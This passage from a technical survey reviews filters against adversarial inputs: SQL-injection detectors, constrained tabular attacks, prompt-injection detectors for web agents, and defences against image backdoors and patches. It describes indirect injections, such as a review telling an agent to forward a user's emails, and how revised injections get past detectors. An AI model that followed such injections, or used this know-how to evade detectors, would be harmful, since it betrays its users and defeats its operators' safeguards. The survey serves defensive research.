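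The same researchers tested another detector with a gradient-based attack, but they altered the outputs of its classifiers instead of the query. *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (Musoke, Badii and Ashlam, 2026) describes a detector that gives a language model's representation of the query to three classifiers. Each classifier outputs two probabilities, and a small neural network combines the six numbers into a decision. The researchers hardened this network with the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack described earlier for images, and then tested it with the same method. Its accuracy was 99.77% under attack and 99.81% without it.

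The attack changes the six internal numbers by up to 0.10 each. A real attacker can change them only by changing the query, and may be unable to produce the combination used in the attack. The test also leaves out attacks that take many small steps, which are usually stronger. Musoke and colleagues acknowledge both limits and added a test with real queries. They applied five standard rewrites to 2,291 attacks, and the most effective one lowered the share detected from 99.7% to 96.4%, so missed attacks rose from 6 to about 83.

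That is a modest loss, but the rewrites were fixed in advance, without a search for the combination that would best evade this detector. An unhardened SVM, one of the simpler classifiers, still caught 97.2% under the same rewrite. Hardening the network against changes to its six inputs therefore gave it no visible advantage against changes to the query.

*Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (2026) calls language models promising for writing SQL injections that test a firewall, because they have learned SQL syntax. The models could be used to search for injections that get past the firewall, which these tests do not do.

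A filter is harder to evade if it uses evidence that the attacker cannot easily rewrite. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Honeypot-Based Request-Response Context Dataset for Improved SQL Injection Detection Performance*, collected 140,973 requests together with the database's responses. Training on both, instead of on the requests alone, raised the accuracy of two kinds of neural detector by more than 40% on some tasks. The response can show that an injection worked, however well the request was disguised. It exists only after the database has run the query, though, so a filter that relies on it could stop stolen data from leaving but could not prevent an injected command from deleting a table.

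The system in Branco, Cogo and Medeiros (2026), *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System*, also detects attacks after they occur. It sorts suspicious server log entries into eight kinds of injection with 95% accuracy and alerts security staff.

A filter can also describe valid requests instead of attacks. *WAPP* (2026) learns from live traffic what each kind of request to a site should look like, and tests the resulting restrictions on attacks that the standard rules let through. For example, if a field should hold only a number, an attacker cannot rewrite an SQL fragment to fit. The approach helps less with free-text fields, where almost anything is valid.

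### Constraints between the fields of a table

Tables take the idea of valid input further, because the fields also constrain one another. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, divide these constraints into four types:

- Some fields are outside the attacker's control, such as those that a lender fills in on a loan application.
- A field may have an upper or lower limit. A network packet, for example, can hold at most 1,500 bytes.
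- A field may accept only whole numbers or a fixed list of categories.
- Fields may be related. The host name in a web address cannot be longer than the whole address, and the instalments of a loan have to agree with its amount and interest rate.

Attacks designed for images do not account for the constraints on a table's values. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that an unconstrained attack put values as high as 247,739 in the columns that encode a person's state, where one column should hold a 1 and the rest 0. A simple validity check would reject such a row, and Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, assume that the system they test has one. The check needs no training, and if its constraints are correct, it never rejects a genuine row.

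Many studies do not establish how many harmful changes are still possible within the constraints, which is the important question. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) examined 53 studies and found that only 13 accounted for all three of fixed fields, valid values and relations between fields. According to Simonetto and colleagues, unless a neural network has had adversarial training, its resistance to unconstrained attacks is a poor indicator of its resistance to attacks that satisfy the constraints.

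### How often valid attacks succeed

The method in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* combines two searches. The first follows the gradient, as image attacks do, but subtracts a penalty for each broken constraint:

maximise ℓ(h(x′), y) − Σᵢ penalty(x′, ωᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong the classifier h is about the altered row x′, whose correct label is y. The penalty is zero when x′ satisfies constraint ωᵢ. After each step, the method recalculates any field that must equal a formula of other fields. If this search fails, the second search keeps a population of altered rows, repeatedly combines and mutates them, and selects those that come closest to fooling the classifier with a small, valid change. An attack that breaks any constraint counts as a failure.

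Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural network designs on four datasets and limited perturbations to an L2 norm of 0.5. *Tabular Bench* adds a malware dataset. The table shows the range across the five designs. The percentages cover only the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses or botnet traffic, so for a security classifier they are true-positive rates.

| Dataset | Constraints | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, under attack | Under attack, after adversarial training |
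|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 14 | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% | 56.2–91.8% |
| Loan applications | 9 | 66.4–69.5% | 0.0–53.6% | 0.0–70.3% |
| Botnet traffic | 360 | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% | 0.2–97.1% |
| Intensive-care survival | 30 | 72.3–79.7% | 5.3–63.8% | 45.2–66.6% |
| Malware | 7 | 93.0–99.0% | 93.0–97.0% | 92.0–99.0% |

Constraints alone do not protect these classifiers. One network's accuracy on phishing addresses fell from 93.6% to 8.9%, even though every successful attack satisfied all 14 constraints. An earlier gradient attack that also respected the constraints had lowered accuracy only to 91.9%. Testing with that attack alone would have made the constraints look like an excellent defence.

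More constraints do not guarantee safety either. Botnet traffic has 360 of them, and two of the five networks withstood every attack on it, but a third network's accuracy fell to zero. When Simonetto and colleagues ran the second search for 1,000 rounds instead of 100, the accuracy of two more networks fell to zero. The attacks barely affected the malware classifiers. Each malware record has 24,222 fields, and most of them appear in every constraint, which makes valid changes hard to find, but a longer or better search might still find some.

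Adversarial training often helped, sometimes a great deal. On loan applications, it raised one network's accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%. But it ruined some other networks, including one whose accuracy on unaltered applications dropped from 67.4% to zero.

Even the good results call for caution because they cover only one class. A network that labels every row as phishing would score 100% under any attack while raising a false alarm on every legitimate address. After adversarial training, one network's accuracy without an attack rose from 79.7% to 98.4% on the intensive-care data, which may be partly because it had become more likely to predict death.

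Attacks are still improving. The method in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) fooled a loan classifier as often as earlier constrained attacks did, with much smaller violations of the relations between fields.

### Constraints learned from data

Experts wrote the constraints in those tests by hand, which is slow and has to be repeated for every kind of table. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, instead extract constraints from examples. Each constraint lists values that should not occur together. For instance, a web page whose links are all empty cannot have 20% of them leading to other sites. The extraction tolerates a few exceptions, so that one faulty record does not eliminate a useful constraint.

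Like a detector, a set of learned constraints has a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured this on records of a bank's marketing calls. With 5,000 constraints, the set rejected 75.1% of the records they had deliberately corrupted, but also 11.7% of genuine ones. With 100 constraints, it rejected 0.9% of genuine records but only 7.1% of corrupted ones. Most services could not use the larger set as a filter because it rejects too many genuine records.

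An attacker can use the constraints as a guide to what will look genuine. CaFA first alters the row to fool the classifier, treating each field according to its type and limiting each numerical change to a thirtieth of the field's range. It can also change as few fields as possible. A logic solver then adjusts a few values until the row satisfies the learned constraints. The attacker in these tests knows the classifier's parameters and has sample data.

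Against a simple neural network, an ordinary gradient attack fooled the classifier on every phishing record, but only 0.3% of the altered records satisfied the constraints. That share was 4.9% for the bank records and 3.5% for a set of income records. CaFA's altered records both fooled the network and satisfied the constraints in 67.0% of cases for phishing, 28.4% for the bank and 32.5% for income. The constraints therefore stop nearly all attacks that ignore them, and a smaller but still substantial share of attacks designed to satisfy them.

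On the bank records, CaFA's success rate fell from about 78% with a poor set of constraints to about 30% with a good one. If the learned constraints miss a real relation between fields, the successes include some records that could not exist in practice.

Ben-Tov and colleagues edited 11 real phishing pages by hand to test whether the altered records could be turned into working pages. In the best case, about 55% of the pages evaded the classifier while looking the same to a visitor. Adding the learned constraints did not improve on changing as few fields as possible, because the constraints missed subtle relations between the proportions of different kinds of link.

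## Filters for text and web pages read by language models

A language model receives its task and its reading material as one stream of text, and attackers exploit this through prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an agent, a model that can act through tools such as a browser, to compare hotels. If a guest review contains an instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger, the agent may follow it as if it were part of the task. Researchers call this an indirect injection because the attacker plants the instruction in material that the model reads later. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model.

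A language model has to interpret everything it reads, whereas a website can keep user input separate from its database queries. Nothing in the text reliably shows which instructions the model should follow, so many operators use a detector to screen text before the model reads it.

The model must be able to read the attacker's text, so a detector has something to look for. But instructions in ordinary language follow no special grammar, and harmless pages are full of them too, such as button labels and help texts. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested hand-written text patterns on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. The patterns caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to disregard its earlier instructions, but only 35 to 45% of subtler injections without such keywords.

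*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 991 hostile texts from attacks on web agents, and its annotators found an explicit instruction in only 601. The others influence the model through context alone. Prompt injection therefore falls between SQL injection and pixel perturbations in how easily fixed patterns can catch it. A learned detector can catch attacks that fixed patterns miss, but a later section covers a proof that some prompts evade any filter that uses little compute.

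### A benchmark of matched web pages

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues released BrowseSafe++, a collection of 38,675 pairs of web pages. Each pair contains a page with an injection and the same page without it.

Most of the injections come from real websites. Chen and colleagues started with 1.15 million pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. Each page had either been flagged by a classifier or matched one of 25 text patterns. After duplicates were removed, three language models judged each page twice. The researchers kept the pages that were judged to contain a working injection at least four times out of six, which left about 58,000. Another model then replaced names, brands and other private details on each page but left the injection unchanged. After further checks, 32,187 pairs had an injection from a live website. The other 6,488 reuse injections from an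 earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe.

This selection probably favours injections that models can already recognise, since any that the first classifier and the text patterns both missed were left out of the collection. About 96% of the injections are explicit in style. Results on the benchmark may therefore be weak evidence about subtler attacks.

Each page comes in four views, because different agents read the web in different ways:

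- HTML is the page's source code.
- Markdown keeps the text and simple formatting.
- The accessibility tree lists the page's elements in the form used by assistive software such as screen readers.
- The screenshot is a picture of the whole page.

Chen and colleagues checked that every injection appears in all four views. If one was missing from a view, they moved it elsewhere on the page or dropped the pair. A detector's results in different views are therefore for the same attacks.

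### How the paired training works

Chen and colleagues used 29,500 pairs to train two detectors, together called BrowseSafe-Guard, and kept 9,175 for testing. Both start from the same small language model with 0.8 billion parameters. One reads any of the three text views and the other reads screenshots.

Let x⁺ be the page with the injection, x⁻ its clean copy, and f(x) the detector's logit. For each pair, training minimises

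L(x⁺, x⁻) = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

BCE is the cross-entropy loss for a single page. The function softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) is close to zero when u is very negative and close to u when u is large. The last term therefore penalises the detector unless the attacked page scores well above its clean copy. The margin m is 0.5, and the weight λ is 0.75 for the text detector and 0.5 for the screenshot detector.

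If both pages get the same score, the softplus term is 0.97. It falls to 0.01 if the attacked page scores 5 points higher, and rises to 3.53 if it scores 3 points lower. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as an ordinary "click here" button, leaves the difference unchanged, so the detector can reduce this term only by responding to the injection.

The two cross-entropy terms are still necessary because the deployed detector has no clean copy of a page to compare with. It must score attacked pages high and clean pages low on a common scale, so that a single threshold can separate them. Chen and colleagues do not report results for a detector trained without the extra term, so it is unclear how much that term contributes beyond the paired data.

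Long pages are also hard to filter because the injection may be a single sentence among thousands. The text detector trains on an excerpt around the injection and the matching excerpt from the clean copy. In use, it scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and assigns the page the highest score, so harmless text elsewhere on the page cannot lower it. However, a longer page has more windows, each of which could cause a false alarm.

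### Results on the text views

The table compares BrowseSafe-Guard with general models that received written instructions for classifying pages but no training on the benchmark. It lists each model's F1 score, with the false-positive rate in brackets. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and the share of alarms that are real, on a scale up to 100.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
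|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 (1.4%) | 93.3 (7.4%) | 93.0 (5.8%) | 93.3 (6.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 (14.3%) | 91.3 (15.1%) | 91.6 (13.8%) | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 (21.0%) | 89.0 (21.2%) | 89.7 (19.1%) | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 (4.0%) | 84.9 (3.8%) | 84.4 (4.8%) | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.0 (45.9%) | 79.5 (33.3%) | 83.2 (26.4%) | 78.7 (28.1%) |
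| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 (66.9%) | 71.8 (68.7%) | 72.6 (71.1%) | 64.8 (33.8%) |

BrowseSafe-Guard has the highest F1 score in every view, mainly because it raises fewer false alarms. GPT-6 Astra's results imply that it catches 96 to 97% of attacks. It catches about as many as BrowseSafe-Guard on HTML and slightly more on the other two text views, but it flags at least twice as many clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely flags a clean page but misses about a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

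The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard because it was trained on pages from the same collection. Its lead on HTML may also come from the tags around each injection, which HTML preserves and which could contain traces of how Chen and colleagues inserted the injection into the rewritten page.

Even on HTML, the detector would give an operator many false alarms. At a stricter threshold, it still catches about 97% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.83%. If one page in a thousand contained an injection, only about one alarm in ten would be real. On Markdown and the accessibility tree, similarly strict thresholds reduce the share of attacks caught to about 83%.

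A capable agent may still need a separate detector, because a model that recognises an injection when asked to look for one can follow it while working on something else. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once while carrying out a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that same page as an attack in the classification test.

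### Injections in screenshots

The screenshot detector receives only pixels and a fixed instruction. It scores a small version of the whole page and overlapping full-width strips 1,536 pixels high, then takes the highest score. Its F1 score of 93.3 is about the same as the text detector's on Markdown or the accessibility tree.

A filter can learn to detect an attack in an image when the attack is visible text. The agent must be able to read the injected sentence in the screenshot, so the detector can learn to read it too. The attacker may change the font, colour or wording, but the image must still contain legible text.

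Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does nearly as well on screenshots as on text, but the F1 score of GPT-5.4 nano, another small general model, falls from 78.4 on its best text view to 37.5 on screenshots. Its main problem with screenshots is missed attacks, since its false-positive rate on them is only 6.7%.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) built *SnapGuard*, which searches screenshots of web pages for language that urges an action. It inverts the near-white parts of the screenshot to bring out faint text, then extracts the words with text recognition. It also measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the image, because they found that manipulated pages tend to be unusually smooth. On eight kinds of attack, it reached an F1 score of 75 and took 1.8 seconds per page, compared with 71 and 14.5 seconds for GPT-4o with a written prompt. The test pages differ from those in BrowseSafe++, so the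 two detectors' scores are not comparable.

Detection seems to depend heavily on legible text. Liu and colleagues tested 12 detectors. Some caught explicit instructions and visible image changes with moderate to high accuracy, but they largely failed when the attack had no explicit instruction or used an imperceptible perturbation, a case that a later section covers.

### Attack types missing from the training data

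Many published prompt-injection detectors are versions of DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model that Akhi also used. Akhi's detector classified 75.5% of prompts correctly in a test where most of the attacks were of types absent from its training. On the same test, three published detectors had accuracies of 73.0% (deepset), 78.9% (ProtectAI v1) and 93.6% (ProtectAI v2).

ProtectAI v2 did best largely because it caught all 300 encoded instructions, most of which Akhi's detector missed. Akhi attributes this to a wider range of attacks in ProtectAI's training data. But in a separate set with both hostile and harmless encoded prompts, ProtectAI v2 accepted only 12% of the harmless ones. It seems to treat encoding itself as evidence of an attack, which would have helped its score on the main test, where every encoded prompt was hostile.

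The deepset detector caught every attack but also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts, so its accuracy was only seven percentage points higher than if it had flagged everything. On a public collection of prompts written by people, which was also the source of its training data, it caught 98.3% of the injections and flagged no harmless prompts. ProtectAI v2 caught 36.7% of those injections, and Akhi's detector caught 22.2%.

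### Detectors work on familiar kinds of input

Much of what an agent reads is the output of its tools, such as database records, calendar entries and confirmation messages. *Passing the Test You Trained On* tests 15 released detectors on such outputs. It replays the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo (office work, travel, banking and messaging) and τ-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline). The replay uses no attacker and no language model, so the outputs are certain to be harmless. A third benchmark, BIPIA, places injections in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

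The table gives results for five of the detectors. The first column of figures uses each detector's default threshold. The others use a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless inputs in each benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
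| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The two older DeBERTa detectors at the top would make an agent almost unusable. An agent often calls several tools for one task, and a false alarm on any of them can stop it. ProtectAI v2 would have interrupted 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks and PIGuard 59.8%, with no attack present. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated" the highest possible score. Some newer detectors raise almost no false alarms. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 0.7% of those in τ-bench.

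A filter that detects most attacks on one benchmark may miss many on another. Of the 15 filters, PIGuard is the best at detecting attacks on BIPIA but among the worst on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though none of the attacks used in the test.

Training on the attack text was not enough when the surrounding input was unfamiliar. PIGuard was trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the τ-bench test, but only as short standalone prompts. When the instructions appeared inside tool outputs, it caught 52.1% of the ones it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs was apparently trained on none of the attacks in the three benchmarks, but its training data did include injections planted in documents and tool outputs. The form of the training inputs therefore seems to matter more than the particular attacks in them.

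Harmless text about security is another common source of false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* trains a DeBERTa detector that has an F1 score of 98.8 on ordinary test prompts but blocks 31.4% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Most prompts in its full set of difficult harmless examples score either below 0.1 or above 0.9, so moving the threshold changes few decisions. No threshold brought false alarms on the public prompts below 10% while keeping the F1 score above 95. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms.

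Adding harmless prompts of this kind to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the benchmark in a similar style, but many false alarms remained on the prompts from public collections. Both harmless and attack examples seem to help mainly with inputs that resemble them.

### Confidence scores as a filter

Another approach uses the protected model's own confidence to detect attacks. It needs no second model, but it is not strictly an input filter because it acts after the model has answered. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, tested it on models that sort text into categories. In their main experiment, the attacker adds a note to a news article to make the model choose the wrong topic, which they call a hijack. The safeguard raises an alarm when 1 − p exceeds a threshold,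 where p is the probability the model gives to its chosen topic.

Confidence was usually lower for hijacked answers than for ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. But when Yao and colleagues set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 5%, the safeguard missed 36% to 73% of the hijacks that a simple note caused on three language models.

The models are almost certain about most ordinary articles. To flag no more than 5% of these articles, the safeguard can flag only very uncertain answers, which in one run meant those with a p below roughly 0.62 to 0.72, depending on the model. The safeguard did not flag a hijacked answer with a p of 0.73, although it was less confident than nearly all ordinary answers.

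The attacker can also influence the score. When the note claimed that the false topic was certain, 95 to 100% of the resulting hijacks passed. A second language model did not help because it chose the same false topic in at least 99% of these cases.

Separating instructions from data worked better. Yao and colleagues put markers around the article and told the model, in the developer's instructions, to treat everything between the markers as data. The note that claimed certainty then succeeded on only 1 to 3% of articles. This defence makes the model less likely to obey the injection without having to detect it.

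### Attacks revised against a target

Injections that an attacker revises against a particular target succeed far more often than fixed ones. Chen and colleagues found that agents without a detector followed the original injections on at most 4% of tasks and revised ones on 31 to 95%, depending on the model. Because no detector was involved, these figures don't measure how well BrowseSafe-Guard resists revised attacks.

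A separate experiment placed the text detector in front of one agent, based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections. When the attacker had up to 64 attempts per task, the detector lowered the attack success rate only from 93.6% to 84.2%, and nearly all successful attacks were on pages it had accepted. It also flagged 6.9% of clean pages, which reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 97.9% to 91.2%.

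## Image attacks that leave a recognisable pattern

Filters can work well against image attacks that depend on a particular pattern. Instructions injected into a screenshot depend on legible text, a backdoor trigger has to match something the model learned in training, and an adversarial patch has to fit inside one region of the picture. Some attackers also have to send the model thousands of similar images, which an operator can notice even if no single image looks suspicious.

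### How a backdoor trigger works

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes a model misbehave because someone secretly trained the model to respond to it. The attacker might supply the training data, the computing service or the finished model. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes BadNets, one of the earliest such attacks. The attacker stamps a small pattern on a fraction of the training images and labels them with a target class, so the model learns to associate the pattern with that class. The model still classifies ordinary images correctly, so normal testing does not reveal the backdoor.

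Many triggers follow one formula:

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here p is the pattern, m sets its opacity at each pixel, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For a stamped patch, m is 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere. For a blended trigger, m might be 0.1 everywhere, so a second picture shows faintly through the first. WaNet, a stealthier attack, bends the whole image slightly and smoothly instead of adding a pattern.

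Unlike an adversarial perturbation, a backdoor trigger has to stay close to the pattern the model has learned, so the attacker cannot replace it without tampering with the model again. A filter added later therefore only has to detect that pattern and its close variants.

### Removing a trigger without knowing it

A purifier can disable a trigger that the defender has never seen. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, trained an autoencoder only on legitimate images of handwritten digits and placed it in front of a model with a backdoor. The autoencoder disabled 90.2% of the triggers and lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by about 2%.

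Training on reconstruction alone rewards the filter for making a close copy, and a filter that copies too well will copy the trigger too. Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, therefore added a term to the loss:

L(x, y) = −log p_C(y | x°) + λ · ‖x° − x‖

The filter turns the image x into x°, and p_C(y | x°) is the probability that the protected classifier assigns to the correct label y. The first term penalises a filtered image that looks right but misleads the classifier. The second is the usual reconstruction error.

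The table shows how often two kinds of trigger still worked after filtering. Without a filter, both worked more than 99% of the time. GTSRB contains traffic signs and CelebA contains faces.

| Training of the filter | WaNet: CIFAR-10 | WaNet: GTSRB | WaNet: CelebA | Blended picture: CIFAR-10 | Blended picture: GTSRB | Blended picture: CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 34.9% | 62.3% | 76.5% | 35.9% | 52.6% | 73.6% |
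| Reconstruction and classification | 4.8% | 9.8% | 15.2% | 37.5% | 52.3% | 59.4% |
| Both terms, plus compression | 4.0% | 3.7% | 8.3% | 10.5% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| Both terms, plus invented triggers | 1.2% | 0.5% | 12.8% | 2.0% | 7.5% | 18.4% |

The classification term accounted for most of the improvement against WaNet, even though the filter was trained only on clean images. One likely reason is that, without the term, the filter's slight distortions resembled WaNet's warp and set off the backdoor. On GTSRB, the filter lowered the infected classifier's accuracy on clean images by 10.7 percentage points without the term and by 0.1 points with it.

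The term barely helped against blended pictures on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Clean training images contain no faint second picture, so training on them did not teach the filter to remove one. Do and colleagues tried two remedies. One penalises the filter for passing on too much information about the image, which forces it to drop faint detail. The other uses a second network to generate triggers that still fool the classifier after filtering, and trains the filter to undo them. This second filter also did better against WaNet, even though the generated triggers all follow the blending formula and WaNet does not.

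When a stamped trigger covered about half of a CIFAR-10 image, the compressing filter still cut the attack's success rate to 7.2%. But accuracy on those images was 77.7 percentage points lower than on clean ones, because the filter could not restore what the trigger had covered. For triggers this large, Do and colleagues suggest using the filter as a detector and rejecting any image whose label changes after filtering. This caught about 93% of the images with the large trigger, with a false-positive rate of 14%.

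### Newer trigger filters

The filters from 2022 need clean, labelled images and access to the classifier's parameters. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) needs neither. Its filter uses a separate model to describe the picture's content, blurs the picture to destroy any trigger, and then uses an image generator, guided by the description, to restore the detail. It reduced WaNet's success rate to 1.4% on CIFAR-10, 5.7% on GTSRB and 1.2% on a ten-class selection from ImageNet.

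The blurring and restoration can also damage clean images. On GTSRB, the WaNet-infected classifier's accuracy on these images fell from 98.1% to 81.6%. *REFINE* (2025) addresses the limits of this kind of preprocessing by training the input transformation together with a new mapping from the classifier's outputs to labels.

Another approach is to find the trigger and repaint only that part of the image. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) divide the image into regions, repaint each one in turn with plausible content, and check whether the classifier's label changes. Repainting the main object would also change the label, so the method ignores any region larger than a quarter of the image. It then repaints all the suspicious regions together. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate from 97.9% to 3.8%, but also lowered accuracy on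 clean images from 91.9% to 85.8%.

The search is less effective when the trigger differs from image to image. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) says such triggers break a common assumption behind detectors, that a backdoor uses a small set of reusable patterns. These triggers still worked 16.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 after Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's filter had repainted the image. Rewriting the whole image may work better against them. The compressing filter from 2022 reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack to 3.1%, although on a different classifier.

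An attacker who expects a filter can also prepare for it before training the model. The simple filter ShrinkPad shrinks each image and pads the border, which moves any trigger. In Yu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of an ordinary stamped trigger to 2.9%. But a stamped trigger worked 91.1% of the time if the attacker had trained the model to recognise it after such transformations. Wang and colleagues describe a similar attack that survives image compression, with a success rate above 97%.

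SemPurify stopped nearly all of the transformed triggers, but the attacks in its tests are older than the filter, so nobody had designed them to survive it. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), an invisible trigger still worked 51% to 82% of the time after the images had been cleaned by an earlier filter that uses an image generator.

### Adversarial patches

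An adversarial patch is a region of an image that the attacker can fill with any pixel values, for example by putting a printed sticker in front of a camera. Unlike a backdoor trigger, it works on models that nobody has tampered with. The attacker changes nothing outside the patch, so hiding the whole patch removes the attack.

The defender does not know where the patch is, and so tries a set of masks that overlap enough for at least one to cover it wherever it lies. A simple detector raises an alarm if any masked copy gets a different label from the full picture. PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, also recovers the correct label. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, describe how it works:

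1. Label the image, and then label a copy with each mask.
2. If a masked copy gets a different label from the image, add every mask to it in turn as a second mask.
3. If the label of that copy stays the same under every second mask, return it.
4. If no copy passes this test, return the image's original label.

This guarantees a correct label for any image that the classifier labels correctly under each mask alone and under each pair of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image, and mask A covers it. With mask A applied, the patched image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so its label is correct and stays correct under any second mask. If another mask B gives a wrong label, the procedure also tries B together with A, which hides the patch and restores the correct label, so the copy with mask B fails the test. The procedure therefore returns the correct label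 whatever the patch contains, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

The guarantee holds only for patches up to the size the defender planned for. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) calculate how many masks the guarantee requires. A mask of width M fully covers a patch of width p only if the patch's centre lies within a stretch of width M − p, so a picture of width L needs L / (M − p) masks in each direction, rounded up.

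For example, in a picture 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of the area. Masks 88 pixels wide give four positions in each direction, or 16 masks, and each hides up to 15% of the picture. If the patch is 64 pixels wide, or 8% of the area, the same number of masks requires a width of 120 pixels, and each hides up to 29%. The classifier has to be right with any two masks applied at once, which becomes difficult when so little of the picture is visible.

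*PatchDEMUX* (2025) applied the method to classifiers that give a picture several labels and found this effect there too. The guaranteed performance was fairly strong for patches covering up to 2% of the image, weaker from 8%, and close to zero at 32%.

Trying every pair of masks is also slow, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of masks. Lyu and colleagues apply each mask only once but arrange them so that several cover each possible patch position. They report that this raises the share of images with a guarantee by up to 13.4% compared with PatchCleanser.

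These guarantees start from a clean image, but an operator has only the image that arrived, which may already contain a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a patch changes the label of an image with a guarantee, the patched image cannot pass the same check, because the mask that covers the patch restores the original label, which differs from the patched image's label. PatchCleanser still returns the correct label in this case, but the operator has no proof that it is correct. MRCert uses up to four masks at once to provide that proof, and succeeds for 35.1% of ImageNet images with a patch 16 pixels wide.

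If the attacker can use two patches, one mask may not cover both. The defender then needs two masks to cover the patches and four to guarantee recovering the correct label, which hides even more of the image. If the attacker perturbs the whole image, the classifier has no untouched region to rely on.

### Query histories

A black-box attacker can search for a perturbation by adjusting an image slightly after each answer from the model. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports about 20,000 to 35,000 queries for two standard attacks on an undefended model. The more efficient attacks that NIST describes need fewer queries, but they also send many similar images. A detector can look for these series of near-identical images instead of judging each image separately.

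The first stage of the detector from Lee and colleagues rounds the pixel values coarsely, picks small windows from each image and compares them with windows from earlier queries. It groups images that share enough windows into a series. Similarity alone would also flag a security camera that sends nearly identical frames, so the second stage examines the model's answers.

Once a series has 15 images, the second stage tracks the probability, across the series, of the class that the model predicted for the first image. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift, and a statistical test for correlation over time can detect the drift. The probability could also drift in harmless video, for instance as a car approaches the camera, but in each of two tests the detector flagged none of the 100 series of camera frames.

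Lee and colleagues also hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera frames. Averaged over five attacks, the detector caught essentially all the attack queries, with a false-positive rate of zero on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, where it reached 9% for one attack. Blacklight, an earlier detector that uses only similarity, caught 97% of the attack queries on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, with false-positive rates of 31% and 42%. A rate of 6% would still be far too high for a service that attackers rarely target, although the rate might be lower on most services because they would receive a smaller share of camera frames.

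An adaptive attacker can try to make the queries look unrelated. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by changing one pixel value in each window it might compare. To make this harder, their own detector adds secret random offsets before rounding the pixel values.

They then tested its first stage against OARS, an attack that probes a detector to learn how much random noise will hide the similarity between queries, then adds that much noise to its own. OARS failed on all 20 images from each dataset within 50,000 queries. Against Blacklight, it succeeded on 35% or 55% of the ImageNet images, depending on the underlying attack, but on none of the CIFAR-10 images.

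This is encouraging, but an attack with a true success rate of up to about 14% could plausibly fail in all 20 attempts. OARS was also not designed for this detector. An attacker who knows both stages could shuffle the queries to hide the drift, or send them slowly, since the detector may discard a series that has not grown recently.

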